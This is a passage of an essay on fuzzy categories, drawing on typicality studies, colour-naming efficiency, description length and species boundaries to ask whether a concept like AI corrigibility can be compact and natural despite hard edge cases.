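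People are also poor at telling which of their own judgments are unstable. Hampton asked one group to answer "true" or "false" to statements such as "an olive is a fruit". He let a second group also answer "unsure", and told them to do so unless they were completely certain. When both groups answered again two weeks later, people in the second group who had said that something was definitely true or definitely false changed their minds just as often as people in the first group. They should have done so less often if they had put all their doubtful cases under "unsure". Trainers who want to leave hard cases out of their examples therefore can't simply ask each labeller to flag them. Comparing several labellers, or asking the same one twice, would probably find more.

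Hampton and two colleagues found that telling people what the categories were for made almost no difference to how much they disagreed or changed their minds. They told some people that they were advising on tax and import rules, and others that they were organising a search engine. In Labov's study, mashed potato in the vessel did shift people's answers, but it changed the facts about the vessel, whereas Hampton's instructions changed only the purpose of the question.

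### Why some odd numbers seem odder than others

A category can have better and worse examples without membership being a matter of degree, as Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) showed in *What some concepts might not be*. They repeated the usual typicality experiments with fruit, vegetables, sports and vehicles, but added categories that seem to have exact definitions, including odd numbers, even numbers and plane geometry figures.

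People gave graded ratings to members of the exact categories too, rating 3, for example, as a better odd number than 447. They were also quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to their category. In a third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues first asked people whether being an odd number is a matter of degree. People said it wasn't, but still gave graded ratings afterwards.

A whole number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder of one, so no whole number is a borderline case. Yet people rate some odd numbers as more typical than others, so graded typicality doesn't prove that a category has a fuzzy boundary. Furniture does have a fuzzy boundary, but the evidence for this is that people disagree about what counts as furniture and change their minds about it.

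Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept may have two parts, a core that determines what belongs and a procedure for recognising members quickly. The rule about remainders would be the core of "odd number". The recognition procedure might rely on familiar examples such as 3 and 7, which would explain the ratings. On this view, typicality may reflect only the recognition procedure. Likewise, an AI that stops when told to may seem a more typical case of corrigibility than one that reports a broken shutdown button, but that is no reason to think the second is only partly corrigible.

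### When typicality does track membership

The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used a similar point against prototype theory. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are fully birds, so they concluded that typicality and membership must depend on different things. Hampton replied that both could still depend on similarity to a prototype. As similarity increases, typicality keeps rising, but membership rises only through the borderline cases and then stays at its maximum. Similarly, a teacher can use the same marks to rank students and to decide who passes, so two students can both pass even though one has far better marks.

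Hampton's evidence comes partly from McCloskey and Glucksberg. When he plotted their results for 482 items, the share of people who accepted an item as a member rose with its typicality along an S-shaped curve. The share was close to zero for very untypical items, rose steeply in the middle, and was close to one for very typical items. The fit was good but not perfect. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton traces some of the exceptions to unfamiliar items and to associations that have nothing to do with membership. For instance, people may rate an obscure fruit as untypical just because they have never eaten it.

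He and two colleagues later turned the idea into a formula for the probability that person $p$ accepts item $i$ as a member:

$$P(i,p) = \frac{e^{\alpha(\beta_i - \theta_p)}}{1 + e^{\alpha(\beta_i - \theta_p)}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the item's similarity to the prototype, $\theta_p$ is how much similarity the person demands, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the answers change around that point. When $\beta_i = \theta_p$, the probability is one half. The researchers fitted the formula to verdicts from 250 people on 24 items in each of eight categories. According to Hampton, it fitted well with a single value of $\alpha$ for each category, and the estimated similarities correlated at about 0.95 with separate ratings of typicality.

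For one category, the formula replaces 6,000 yes-or-no verdicts with 275 numbers: 24 similarities, 250 personal thresholds and one value of $\alpha$. This is some evidence that combination vagueness is compatible with compactness, because items that differ in many features can still fall roughly along one scale. But the formula takes the similarities as given, and a rule for working them out for a new item could be long.

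This scale also describes a population better than it describes one person. Hampton reports that when people judged two colours near the border between blue and purple, they put them in the wrong order in only eight of nearly 6,000 trials. But he found that their verdicts on two borderline members of a category such as fruit were effectively independent. A labeller may therefore be less able to rely on penumbral connections, such as "if this draft is manipulative, so is that one", when the drafts differ in several features.

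His reply fails for odd numbers. The number 4 is closer to 3 than 447 is, and about as familiar as 3, but 447 is odd and 4 isn't. Similarity doesn't decide which numbers are odd, so we can't use typicality to find the boundary. Similarity does seem to decide what counts as furniture, and middling typicality is a useful sign that an item may be a hard case. We can't tell which kind of concept we have from typicality ratings alone. We also need to know whether people agree about membership and stick to their answers.

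### What people do when nobody teaches them

Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) found in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* that people seldom sort new things by family resemblance without being told to. We might expect them to do so more often if family resemblance holds everyday categories together.

They showed people drawings of invented animals that varied in four features, such as the length of the tail and the number of legs. Each feature had two possible values, which we can write as 1 and 0. The animals fell into two families of five:

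- 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111
- 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000

Every animal in the first family has at least three 1s, and every animal in the second has at least three 0s. But when people had to divide the animals into two groups, they nearly always sorted by one feature, such as tail length, and ignored the rest. They usually still did this when the experimenters varied the drawings and the instructions.

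Sorting the ten animals by one feature puts eight of them in the right family. A learner being taught the two families who looked only at tails would therefore seem to be doing well, and would misplace only the two animals whose tails don't match their other features. A learner who prefers simple rules may likewise use one item from a list of loosely connected features as a proxy for all of them. The mistake would show up in examples where the features don't all occur together. Such examples are rare in ordinary experience, but hard cases tend to be among them.

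This is compatible with the letter-string results. The students who learned the strings were told after every answer whether they were right, while the people sorting animals had no correct answer to find. Together, the experiments suggest that people can learn a family-resemblance category from feedback but rarely invent one.

Medin and his colleagues also found that people were more willing to group things by several features when they could see a reason for those features to go together. Everyday categories often supply one, and Rosch makes it a basic principle of categorisation that attributes in the world we perceive don't occur in arbitrary combinations. Creatures with wings, for example, are more likely to have feathers than creatures with fur are. The animals in the experiment had no such link between their tails and their legs. A learner given the parts of corrigibility as an unexplained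 list would likewise see no reason for them to go together, and might well settle for obedience. A learner who understood why an AI that accepts shutdown should also report a broken shutdown button would have a reason to expect the parts to go together, and could use it when an example showed only some of them.

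## What colour words show about compactness

So far, the evidence that a fuzzy concept can be compact has come from heaps, whose hard cases lie mostly along one scale, and from Hampton's formula, which takes each item's similarity to the prototype as given. Colour words are a stricter test because colours vary in hue, lightness and saturation, and psychologists have measured how different they look from one another. Linguists have also recorded how people name the same set of colours in more than a hundred languages. We can therefore roughly count the bits a fuzzy word takes and compare that with the number a sharp one takes.

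### How people name 330 colours

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay claimed that all languages draw their basic colour words from the same eleven categories. They had studied only 20 languages. Anthropologists objected that Berlin and Kay had interviewed too few people, that all of these people also spoke English, and that the interviews took place around San Francisco instead of where the languages came from.

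Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes the much larger study that began in 1976 to test the claim. Missionary linguists collected data from an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages, from 45 families. They used 330 colour chips. Of these, 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each as saturated as possible, and the other ten ran from white through grey to black. They showed each person the chips one at a time, in a scrambled order, and asked for a short name for each. Afterwards they laid out the whole palette and asked for the best example of each word.

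Regier, Kay and Cook found that speakers of different languages largely agreed about the best examples of colour words. The speakers' choices clustered near the English prototypes of white, black, red, green, yellow and blue. The average best example of a colour such as red differed slightly between languages, but speakers of the same language differed from one another much more.

The categories around these best examples also tend to fall in similar places across languages. Kay and Terry Regier tested this by rotating each language's naming pattern a random distance around the circle of hues, so that a word for red might cover orange or purple. They did this 1,000 times for the whole survey, and the centres of the real categories clustered more tightly than those in any of the rotated versions. That largely answers the anthropologist John Lucy's complaint that researchers found universals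 because they decided for themselves which colour each foreign word counted as. The pattern is a strong tendency rather than a law, because a few languages break it.

People agree much less about borders. Some languages have one word for both green and blue, and speakers of the same language often give different names to a chip that lies between two categories. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, are an extreme case. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, the average person named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and the average tile received eight different names. The most common answer was "don't know". Yet when one person gave several tiles the same name, those tiles fell entirely within one of the widespread categories 74% of the time.

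### Counting the bits

The *description length* of something is the number of bits in its shortest description in an agreed language. We can describe any set of the 330 chips in 330 bits, using one bit per chip to record whether it is in the set. Most sets have no description much shorter than that. There are $2^{330}$ possible sets but fewer than $2^{320}$ descriptions shorter than 320 bits, so fewer than one set in a thousand can have such a short description.

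The chips that people call "green" lie close together, unlike most sets of chips. Suppose two people have the same chart showing how far apart any two chips look. One can then tell the other what "green" covers by naming a central chip and a radius. With 330 possible centres and 20 possible radii, there are 6,600 such regions, so 13 bits are enough to pick one out ($2^{13} = 8{,}192$).

That description has a sharp edge. To blur it, we can borrow Hampton's S-shaped curve, with distance in place of similarity, so that the chance that a speaker says "green" falls gradually:

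$$P(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s\,(d(c) - r)}}$$

Here $d(c)$ is the distance of chip $c$ from the centre, $r$ is the radius and $s$ is how steeply the chance falls. Choosing among 16 possible slopes takes 4 more bits, so the fuzzy version of "green" takes about 17 bits.

Now suppose speakers disagree about 30 chips, and somebody insists on a verdict for each one. If her verdicts follow no pattern, they add 30 bits, for a total of 47. Verdicts with some pattern would add fewer, but a sharp concept with an irregular edge can easily take more than twice as many bits as the fuzzy concept it came from.

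She could instead use the plain circle, which takes only 13 bits to describe. A sharp boundary can therefore have a short description, and making it fuzzy adds to the length. But the plain circle describes how people use the word less accurately, because it treats a chip that half of them call green exactly like one that all of them call green. The fuzzy version uses 4 more bits to capture that difference.

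The fuzzy description is short partly because it leaves the 30 chips undecided. Leaving them undecided is accurate if the word's meaning doesn't settle them either. But anyone who has to put a teal chip in one of two boxes will still need some other way to decide, and so will an AI that has to act on a hard case.

### Why an efficient vocabulary has soft borders

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) argue in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* that blurred borders between colour words are what we should expect from an efficient vocabulary, rather than a defect that better-designed languages would remove.

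In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and wants a listener to know roughly which one. Because she is slightly unsure of the exact shade, they represent her meaning $m$ as a bell-shaped spread of probability around one chip. They place the chips in CIELAB, a standard three-dimensional space in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. The speaker picks a word $w$ with probability $q(w \mid m)$, and the listener works out what she probably meant. The best naming system $q$ is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

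$$F_\beta[q] = I_q(M;W) - \beta\, I_q(W;U)$$

$M$, $W$ and $U$ stand for the speaker's meaning, her word and the actual colour. $I_q(W;U)$ is the system's accuracy, meaning how many bits the word gives the listener about the colour. $I_q(M;W)$ is its complexity, which is how many bits of the speaker's meaning the word preserves on average:

$$I_q(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\, q(w \mid m) \log_2 \frac{q(w \mid m)}{q(w)}$$

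Here $p(m)$ is how often speakers need to express $m$, and $q(w)$ is how often they use the word. $\beta$, which is at least 1, is the weight of a bit of accuracy relative to a bit of complexity. This trade-off is called the *information bottleneck* because everything the listener learns has to pass through the word. If a single word covers all colours, complexity and accuracy are both zero. If each chip has its own word, accuracy is as high as it can be, but complexity reaches about 8.4 bits when all 330 chips are equally common.

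Leaving the border between two colour words vague can be better than fixing it. Suppose there are only three chips, all equally common: a green one, a blue one and a teal one halfway between them. If speakers always call the teal chip "green", the complexity is 0.92 bits. If they call it "green" half the time and "blue" otherwise, the complexity falls to 0.67 bits. The listener loses some accuracy, but only 0.11 bits if we treat teal as an even mixture of the other two. The looser system is therefore better unless $\beta$ is above about 2.3.

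In general, the best system has this form:

$$q_\beta(w \mid m) \propto q_\beta(w)\, e^{-\beta D[m \,\|\, \hat m_w]}$$

$\hat m_w$ is what the listener takes the word to mean, and $D$ measures how far that is from what the speaker meant. As $D$ grows, the chance of using the word falls smoothly, so speakers use both words for a chip when the two fit it about equally well. The borders between words become completely sharp only when $\beta$ is infinite, meaning that only accuracy matters.

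Zaslavsky and colleagues compared this prediction with the World Color Survey and English. For each language, they found the $\beta$ at which it came closest to the best possible system. These values averaged about 1.03, and the languages fell short of the optimum by an average of 0.18. A similar model based on earlier work measured complexity by the number of colour words and predicted sharp borders. Under that model, the shortfall was 0.70.

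To test whether almost any sensible naming system would do well on this measure, they rotated each language's system around the hues in 39 steps, much as Kay and Regier had done. In 93% of the languages, the real system scored better than all its rotated versions, and in the rest it scored better than most of them.

The model also explains why some colours have no settled name. As $\beta$ rises, new categories split off from old ones, and naming is inconsistent around the split. Agarabi and Dyimini, two languages in the survey, both have six main colour categories, but Dyimini has a well-established word for blue, while Agarabi speakers agree less about theirs. The model reproduces this difference with a slightly higher $\beta$ for Dyimini.

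The evidence has some problems. The researchers used the naming data itself to estimate how often people need to refer to each colour, though they tested the model on languages they had left out of the estimate. The model also wrongly predicts a prominent yellow in languages with few colour words, whose main words are for black, white and red. The survey results are averages over about two dozen people, and they would look just as soft if each person had a sharp border in a slightly different place.

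Complexity in this model is also different from description length. Suppose a language had two colour words and assigned each to a random half of the chips. Each use of a word would carry only one bit, but specifying which chips the words covered would take about 330 bits. The model is still relevant to description length because, given the colour space and how often people need each colour, changing the single number $\beta$ produces a series of naming systems with soft borders, and real languages resemble these systems fairly closely.

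Later work mostly supports the model. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) replicated it. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of networks to play a game of telling colours apart, and the networks reached about the same balance of accuracy and complexity as human languages. The effect therefore doesn't seem to need human biology, though it did depend on the networks using discrete symbols. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019), Zaslavsky and others extended the approach to household containers and animals, and it captured parts of the order in which languages seem to acquire words for kinds of animal. This extension matters here because containers and animals, unlike colours, differ in many features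 at once.

### Convex regions and blurred prototypes

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has a more general theory of which concepts are simple for us. He represents concepts as regions in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity and proposes that natural concepts are *convex*. A region is convex if everything between any two of its members also belongs to it. A disc is convex but a ring isn't, because the line between two opposite points on the ring passes through the hole. Kay and Cook report that colour categories across the survey tend to be convex.

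Convexity alone doesn't make a concept compact, because convex regions can still have complicated outlines. But some sets of convex regions can be described very briefly. Scholz (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, explains that choosing one prototype for each category and assigning every point to the nearest prototype always gives convex regions. With eleven colour words and 330 chips, specifying the prototypes takes about 92 bits ($11 \times \log_2 330$), while specifying an arbitrary assignment of words to chips would take about 1,142 bits ($330 \times \log_2 11$).

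The nearest-prototype rule leaves only a thin line between neighbouring categories, which is too sharp for real colour words. In 2013, Igor Douven, Lieven Decock, Richard Dietz and Paul Égré proposed thickening these borders by replacing each prototype with a region of equally good examples, since there isn't one perfect shade of green. They pick one point from each region, draw the lines between categories, and repeat this for every possible choice. A shade is clearly green if it always falls on the green side, and borderline if its side depends on the choice.

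Suppose colours from green to blue lie on a scale from 0 to 100, with the best greens from 20 to 30 and the best blues from 70 to 80. If we choose one point from each range, the dividing line falls midway between them. It can therefore be anywhere from 45 to 55, and the colours in that range are the borderline cases. The four numbers that mark the best examples are enough to define both concepts and their borderline cases, so the borderline cases don't have to be listed separately. As with Fine's sharpenings, though, the borderline zone has exact edges, here at 45 and 55.

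Convex categories also seem easier to learn. In *Ease of Learning Explains Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik generated 300 artificial colour systems and trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 12 units, to name the colours in each. Each system divided 1,331 points in CIELAB among seven words, and the categories ranged from nearly convex to badly scattered. The network learned the more convex systems more accurately, with a correlation of 0.71 between convexity and accuracy. Neither the sizes of the categories nor the settings used to generate them explained much of the difference in accuracy.

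This experiment is limited as evidence about fuzzy concepts because every point had one correct name, which meant it didn't test learning from ambiguous labels. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found that learning and communication together led to human-like colour systems more clearly than ease of learning convex categories did by itself.

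Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, doubt that convexity explains much. They found that rotated versions of real colour systems were also highly convex. Only 13% of real systems were more convex than all their rotated versions, while 93% were more efficient. They also generated nearly a million perfectly convex systems, many of which were very inefficient.

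An efficient category also needn't be convex. Suppose you tell a friend either to walk straight, meaning forwards or backwards, or to turn, meaning left or right. On a circle of directions, "straight" is two separate pieces. If we use a space in which opposite directions count as the same, the two pieces become one and "straight" is convex. So whether a concept has a simple shape depends on the space we put it in.

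### Length depends on the language

The same problem affects description length, and it is the main objection to generalising from colour. The 17-bit description of "green" uses the words "centre", "radius" and "slope", which mean something only to people who already have the chart.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make a related point. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before some future time $t$, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" has the same definition with the two colours swapped. "Grue" looks contrived to us and has a long definition, but "green" would look the same to someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen". She would have to define it as "grue if someone examines it before $t$, and otherwise bleen".

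Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a learner who found "grue" simpler could agree with us about every example until $t$ and then expect newly examined emeralds to be blue. "Grue" would then be the kind of proxy for "green" that worries alignment researchers.

Gärdenfors replies that grue isn't convex. If we add time to the colour space, the region for grue jumps from green to blue at $t$. But Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, ask, as Gärdenfors himself did in 1990, what stops us from choosing a space in which our favourite concept counts as natural. They conclude that his theory describes which concepts are economical for minds like ours, not which ones match divisions in the world. That is a serious criticism of a theory of naturalness, but it matters less for compactness, because what is economical for a learner determines which concepts are short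 for that learner.

Computer scientists have a theorem that limits how much the language matters. If $L_A(x)$ and $L_B(x)$ are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of $x$ in two general-purpose programming languages, then

$$|L_A(x) - L_B(x)| \le c_{AB}$$

for every $x$, where $c_{AB}$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$. The reason is that we can always put a translation program in front of a description from the other language. For a description of a million bits, that might hardly matter. For a concept of 17 bits, the translator could be many times longer than the concept.

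Suppose a learner knows the 330 colour chips only by randomly assigned numbers. Telling her where each chip belongs on the chart takes about 2,290 bits ($\log_2 330!$). If she needs to learn just one colour word, a list of yes-or-no verdicts is shorter, at 330 bits. But once she has the chart, each word takes only 13 bits if it can be described by a plain circle, so by the eighth word the chart and circles together take fewer bits than separate lists.

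People don't have to learn the chart when they learn a colour word, because normal colour vision already gives them something like it. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's network didn't have to learn it either, since its inputs were the CIELAB coordinates of each colour. The two researchers raise the same issue about efficiency theories, whose measures of complexity can depend on which basic terms the theorist chooses.

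### What a concept without a colour space would have to show

Nobody has an equivalent of CIELAB for corrigibility, or for honesty or breakfast. Anyone arguing that such a concept is compact has to fix the language of description before writing the definition, because any concept can be made short by treating it as a basic word. The terms in the definition should also be useful for other things, as the chart is useful for many colour words. If a definition of corrigibility relied on a notion of "proper influence" that had no other use, the explanation of that notion should count towards the definition's length.

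The definition would then have to give the right answers in new cases. One could test this by asking people who had never read it to judge situations that were not used to write it, then comparing their judgments with its answers. If the definition needed another clause for every few situations, it would be turning into a list of verdicts.

A definition of corrigibility should also predict which cases are hard. In the model of Zaslavsky and colleagues, people disagree about teal because "green" and "blue" fit it about equally well. If they disagreed just as much about a colour in the middle of the blue region, the model would be wrong about "blue". Similarly, if informed people disagreed about a case that the definition put at the centre, that would count against it. Disagreement about a case it left evenly balanced would count slightly in its favour.

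Researchers could try to build the missing space for AI behaviour. In the usual method, which Scholz describes, they ask people how similar pairs of items are, arrange the items so that the distances match the answers, and look for the number of dimensions that fits best. Three dimensions are enough for colour. If judgments about AI behaviour also fitted into a few dimensions, and different people produced similar maps, corrigibility might have a description not much longer than that of "green". But Hampton's results on borderline fruits suggest that judgments about more complicated categories may be too unstable for that.

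A short description of corrigibility might not be short enough, because a proxy such as "does whatever its principal will approve of" could have a shorter one. Their lengths must be compared in the learner's own language of description, which for a neural network isn't English.

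## What biological species show about natural kinds

A concept can have a short description without being natural, as the example of the Tuesday pears showed. Philosophers use the term *natural kind* for a grouping that reflects how the world is and not just how people like to sort things. They usually expect findings about some members of a natural kind to apply to the rest. Some also hold that a natural kind must have sharp boundaries. If they are right, the hard cases could be enough to show that corrigibility isn't natural, even if its definition is short.

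Biological species are a good test of the claim that hard edge cases show a concept is not simple and natural. A vet who has treated forty horses expects the next one to have its heart in the same place and to respond to the same drugs, although nobody could say which of the horse's ancestors was the first horse.

### The demand for sharp edges

In *Scientific Essentialism* (2001), the philosopher Brian Ellis argued that natural kinds must have sharp boundaries, using chemistry as his model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) illustrates this condition with chlorine and argon. A chlorine nucleus has 17 protons and an argon nucleus has 18, so no atom can lie between them.

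The University of St Andrews' *Ellis The philosophy of nature Handout 2* (2016) lists this as one of five conditions that Ellis took from chemistry. Chemical kinds also differ in ways that don't depend on anyone's point of view, get their identity from their internal make-up, fall into hierarchies, and have essences, the properties that make them what they are.

Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, quotes Ellis's argument that natural kinds can't merge gradually into one another. Ellis holds that a natural kind has to exist independently of our conventions. If two kinds merged, anyone who wanted to distinguish them would have to draw a line somewhere, and then "it becomes our distinction, not nature's".

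Ellis concluded that species are not natural kinds. Some living species vary continuously into one another, and even the most distinct ones merge if we trace them back far enough. Elephants are easy to tell from everything else alive today, but a line-up of all their ancestors would contain no first elephant. He also thought species lack essences, because members of one species rarely have the same genetic make-up. John Locke reasoned similarly in 1690. He expected gaps between real species, saw only smooth gradations, and decided that the species we name must be conventional.

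Ellis found no natural kinds in ecology, economics or sociology either. Corrigibility would almost certainly fail his test, but elephants also fail it, and we still make successful predictions about them. So findings about some members of a group can carry over to others even if the group fails the test.

Magnus thinks the argument itself is unsound. We need to draw a line only if our word has to be sharper than the kind it names, and he sees no reason why it should be. If a kind fades out gradually, an accurate word for it will fade out in the same place. Even chemistry has kinds with fuzzy edges. Magnus's example is colloids, which are materials with tiny particles of another material spread through them, such as blood, paint or mayonnaise. Chemists' official definition says the particles are "roughly" between a nanometre and a micrometre in size. With much smaller particles the mixture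 is a solution, but the chemists declined to give an exact size at which one becomes the other.

Magnus accepts that borderline cases cause trouble when they are what is being studied. Someone writing about hybrids has to consider mules, even though someone writing about the hearts of horses can ignore them. How often an AI meets or creates hard cases therefore matters for corrigibility, and we can't infer that frequency from the fact that such cases exist.

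Corrigibility could be a natural kind even though corrigible AIs would be man-made. When Magnus wrote, people had produced fewer than a hundred atoms of the element darmstadtium, and its longest-lived known isotope had a half-life of 1.1 minutes. He counts it as a natural kind because its structure and decay follow from physics, not from anyone's wishes, and he thinks Ellis would agree.

### Clusters with something holding them together

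The philosopher Richard Boyd gave the best-known account of how a kind can be both natural and fuzzy. He called such kinds *homeostatic property clusters*. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady, and Boyd thought something similar keeps the typical properties of a species together.

His account begins with a group of properties that occur together much more often than they would by chance. Horses have hooves, long faces, grinding teeth and a gut suited to grass. A horse can lack some of these and still be a horse, so the list isn't a definition in the ordinary sense.

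There must also be a reason the properties occur together. One property may make another more likely, or an underlying mechanism may produce several at once. In horses, interbreeding spreads the same genes through the population, those genes guide similar development, and natural selection removes combinations that work badly, such as a meat-eater's teeth in a grazing animal.

The mechanisms also explain why findings about some members of a species also apply to others. The same mechanisms that gave the forty horses their hearts and livers also shaped the next horse, so the vet isn't relying on a coincidence.

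These mechanisms don't work perfectly. Some individuals have only part of the cluster, and some populations are subject to only some of the mechanisms. For instance, two populations may have stopped interbreeding but still look alike and live in the same way. Boyd's theory therefore predicts hard cases and roughly where they will occur. He held that no further fact or theory would settle some of them, which makes those borderline cases in the strict sense. They are also cases of combination vagueness.

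Boyd went on to argue that sharpening such a kind would make it worse for induction, because any exact definition would either give weight to causally unimportant differences or ignore causally important similarities. Suppose two populations of a bird meet along a river, and of 1,000 birds, 480 are clearly eastern, 480 are clearly western and 40 are mixed. The generalisation "eastern birds sing this song" holds for 456 of the 480 clearly eastern birds, or 95%. A committee then rules that every bird with a wing longer than 62 mm is eastern. This rule classifies all the clear birds correctly but also counts 20 mixed birds as eastern, 10 of which sing the song. The generalisation now holds for 466 of 500 birds, or 93.2%. Ten of the 34 exceptions are among the 20 mixed birds, and the new definition gives no reason to expect that.

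The loss is small in this example, so Boyd's argument doesn't rule out sharp lines for practical purposes. A warden enforcing a hunting ban might reasonably prefer the wing rule. But the loss would be greater if mixed birds were common, or if wing length often didn't match the other features.

Boyd wanted scientists to describe in detail how borderline cases resemble typical members and how they differ, rather than invent precision. Trainers could treat the manager's briefing similarly, recording which features of manipulation a draft has and which it lacks, without labeling every draft "manipulative" or "not manipulative".

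### Naturalness as length of definition

The philosopher David Lewis treated naturalness as a matter of degree. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he held that a few properties are perfectly natural. Mass and charge are his usual examples. Other properties are natural to the extent that we can define them from these without too much complication. If $\ell(P)$ is the length of the shortest definition of $P$ in perfectly natural terms, then

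$$P \text{ is more natural than } Q \quad \text{if} \quad \ell(P) < \ell(Q).$$

This is description length with one language fixed in advance, so a natural concept is compact by definition. It also gives Lewis an answer to Goodman, because "green" has a shorter definition than "grue" when both must be defined in terms of mass and charge.

A kind can have fuzzy edges without scoring worse on this measure. An exact but irregular edge counts against it because specifying that edge makes the kind's description longer, just as adding verdicts on the 30 disputed colour chips lengthened the description of "green".

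Lewis's measure, however, doesn't always match how well findings about some members of a category carry over to others. Having a mass of one kilogram has a very short definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one-kilogram things don't form a natural kind. A one-kilogram bag of sugar and a one-kilogram rabbit are equally hard to push, but we learn nothing about what the rabbit eats by studying the sugar. Conversely, a definition of "mallard" in terms of mass and charge would be extremely long, yet a biologist who dissects a few mallards learns a lot about millions of others.

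The length of a definition is a more reliable guide when the rival concepts are of a similar sort. "Mallard" is shorter than "mallard if it hatched before 2030, and otherwise goose", and it also better predicts what the next bird will be like. Nobody could define corrigibility in terms of particles, but the same is true of "bicycle", so this is no special mark against corrigibility. The comparison that matters is still with rival targets such as pleasing the user.

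### Where one species becomes two

Textbooks often used *ring species* to show how species merge. One example is the greenish warbler, a small songbird whose populations form a ring around the Tibetan Plateau. In the textbook story, each population interbreeds with its neighbours, and their songs and plumage change gradually along the southern side. But where the two ends meet in central Siberia, the birds live side by side and don't interbreed. This resembles the sorites paradox, because neighbouring populations always seem to belong to one species, while the populations at the ends seem to belong to two.

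A 2014 genetic study complicated this account. Miguel Alcaide, Darren Irwin and two colleagues compared DNA from across the birds' genomes and found that gene flow had broken down in the past at more than one place in the ring. One was the western Himalayas, where two distinct forms now meet and hybridise widely. They also found that the Siberian forms had occasionally interbred.

An even more famous example, the herring gull and its relatives around the Arctic, fits the ring species account less well. In 2004, Dorit Liebers and two colleagues studied mitochondrial DNA from 21 kinds of gull. They found that the gulls had diverged largely in geographical isolation, and found no evidence that North American herring gulls had colonised Europe, which the account requires.

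These corrections help Ellis a little, because the warblers and gulls are less continuous than the textbooks claimed. But a wide hybrid zone still contains many birds that don't clearly belong to either form.

Roux, Fraïsse and colleagues (2016), in *Shedding Light on the Grey Zone of Speciation*, provide much broader evidence. They took 61 pairs of animal populations, ranging from nearly identical to long separate, and asked whether each pair still exchanged genes. They compared this with the pair's net divergence, which in its standard form is

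$$D_a = D_{xy} - \frac{\pi_x + \pi_y}{2}$$

Here $D_{xy}$ is the average difference between DNA from the two populations, and $\pi_x$ and $\pi_y$ are the average differences within each population. All three averages cover only positions where a change in the DNA does not change the resulting protein.

Because nobody can watch genes cross between populations over thousands of years, Roux and colleagues simulated 16 versions of each pair's history, some with gene flow continuing today and some without, and checked which versions produced data most like the real data. On 116,000 simulated data sets with known histories, the method gave the right answer with high confidence more than 99% of the time.

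| Net divergence | Pairs | Still exchanging genes | Isolated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Above 2% | 27 | 0 | 23 | 4 |

They call the middle range the *grey zone* of speciation. Its upper boundary may be less clear than these counts suggest, because they also list one pair above 2%, two species of sea fan, as still exchanging genes. We also can't infer from the 12 pairs how common such cases are in nature, since the sample depended on which animals had suitable data.

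Pairs in the grey zone are hard to classify because gene flow between them is uneven as well as weak. In all seven that still exchange genes, genes cross freely in some parts of the genome and meet barriers in others. Appearance, the health of hybrids and genetic ancestry also change at different speeds, so biologists who define species by different criteria reach different conclusions. Even outside the grey zone, official names can be a poor guide to whether populations exchange genes. Eastern and western gorillas are classified as two species, although the analysis found gene flow across the genome. Moroccan and European populations of the Glanville fritillary, a butterfly, share one species name but appear to be isolated from each other.

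The hard cases of species come mostly from features that no longer occur together, yet what zoologists learn from some gorillas or butterflies still applies to others. This answers the objection that pears and heaps are poor comparisons because their hard cases lie along a single scale.

Boyd would also expect the hard cases to fall where the mechanisms that separate populations are only partly in place. Roux and colleagues found that the grey zone covered the same range of divergence regardless of the animals' lifespan or habitat. They suggest that beyond about 2%, hybrids' chromosomes may be too different to pair properly, or the two populations may have built up too many incompatible genes. Both thresholds came from the same 61 pairs, so they needed to be checked on other animals. *Ten years of demographic modelling of divergence and speciation in the sea* (2022) applied them to marine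 animals. Gene flow had more often ended in pairs above 2%, and uninterrupted gene flow mostly occurred below 0.5%. However, pairs that had separated and later met again were spread over the whole range.

### The disputed gap between bacterial species

Bacteria are a harder test for Boyd because they reproduce by dividing. They do exchange genes, but interbreeding doesn't hold their populations together as it does with horses. Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018), in *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries*, claimed that bacteria and similar microbes still fall into distinct species. They made some 8 billion comparisons among about 90,000 genomes. For each pair they calculated the average nucleotide identity, the percentage of DNA letters that match in the stretches the two genomes share. Only 0.2% of pairs fell between 83% and 95%. Treating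 genomes above 95% as one species agreed with the official names more than 98.5% of the time.

Microbiologists don't collect bacteria at random, though. They have sequenced thousands of samples, many of them nearly identical, of *E. coli* and other species that matter in medicine. Murray, Gao and Wu (2021) argued in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species* that this uneven sampling could produce the gap. They simulated a family tree of 3,000 genomes that branched at a constant rate, so it had no real species boundaries. When they gave 30 of the 3,000 genomes two very close relatives each, the results split into two peaks like those in the real data.

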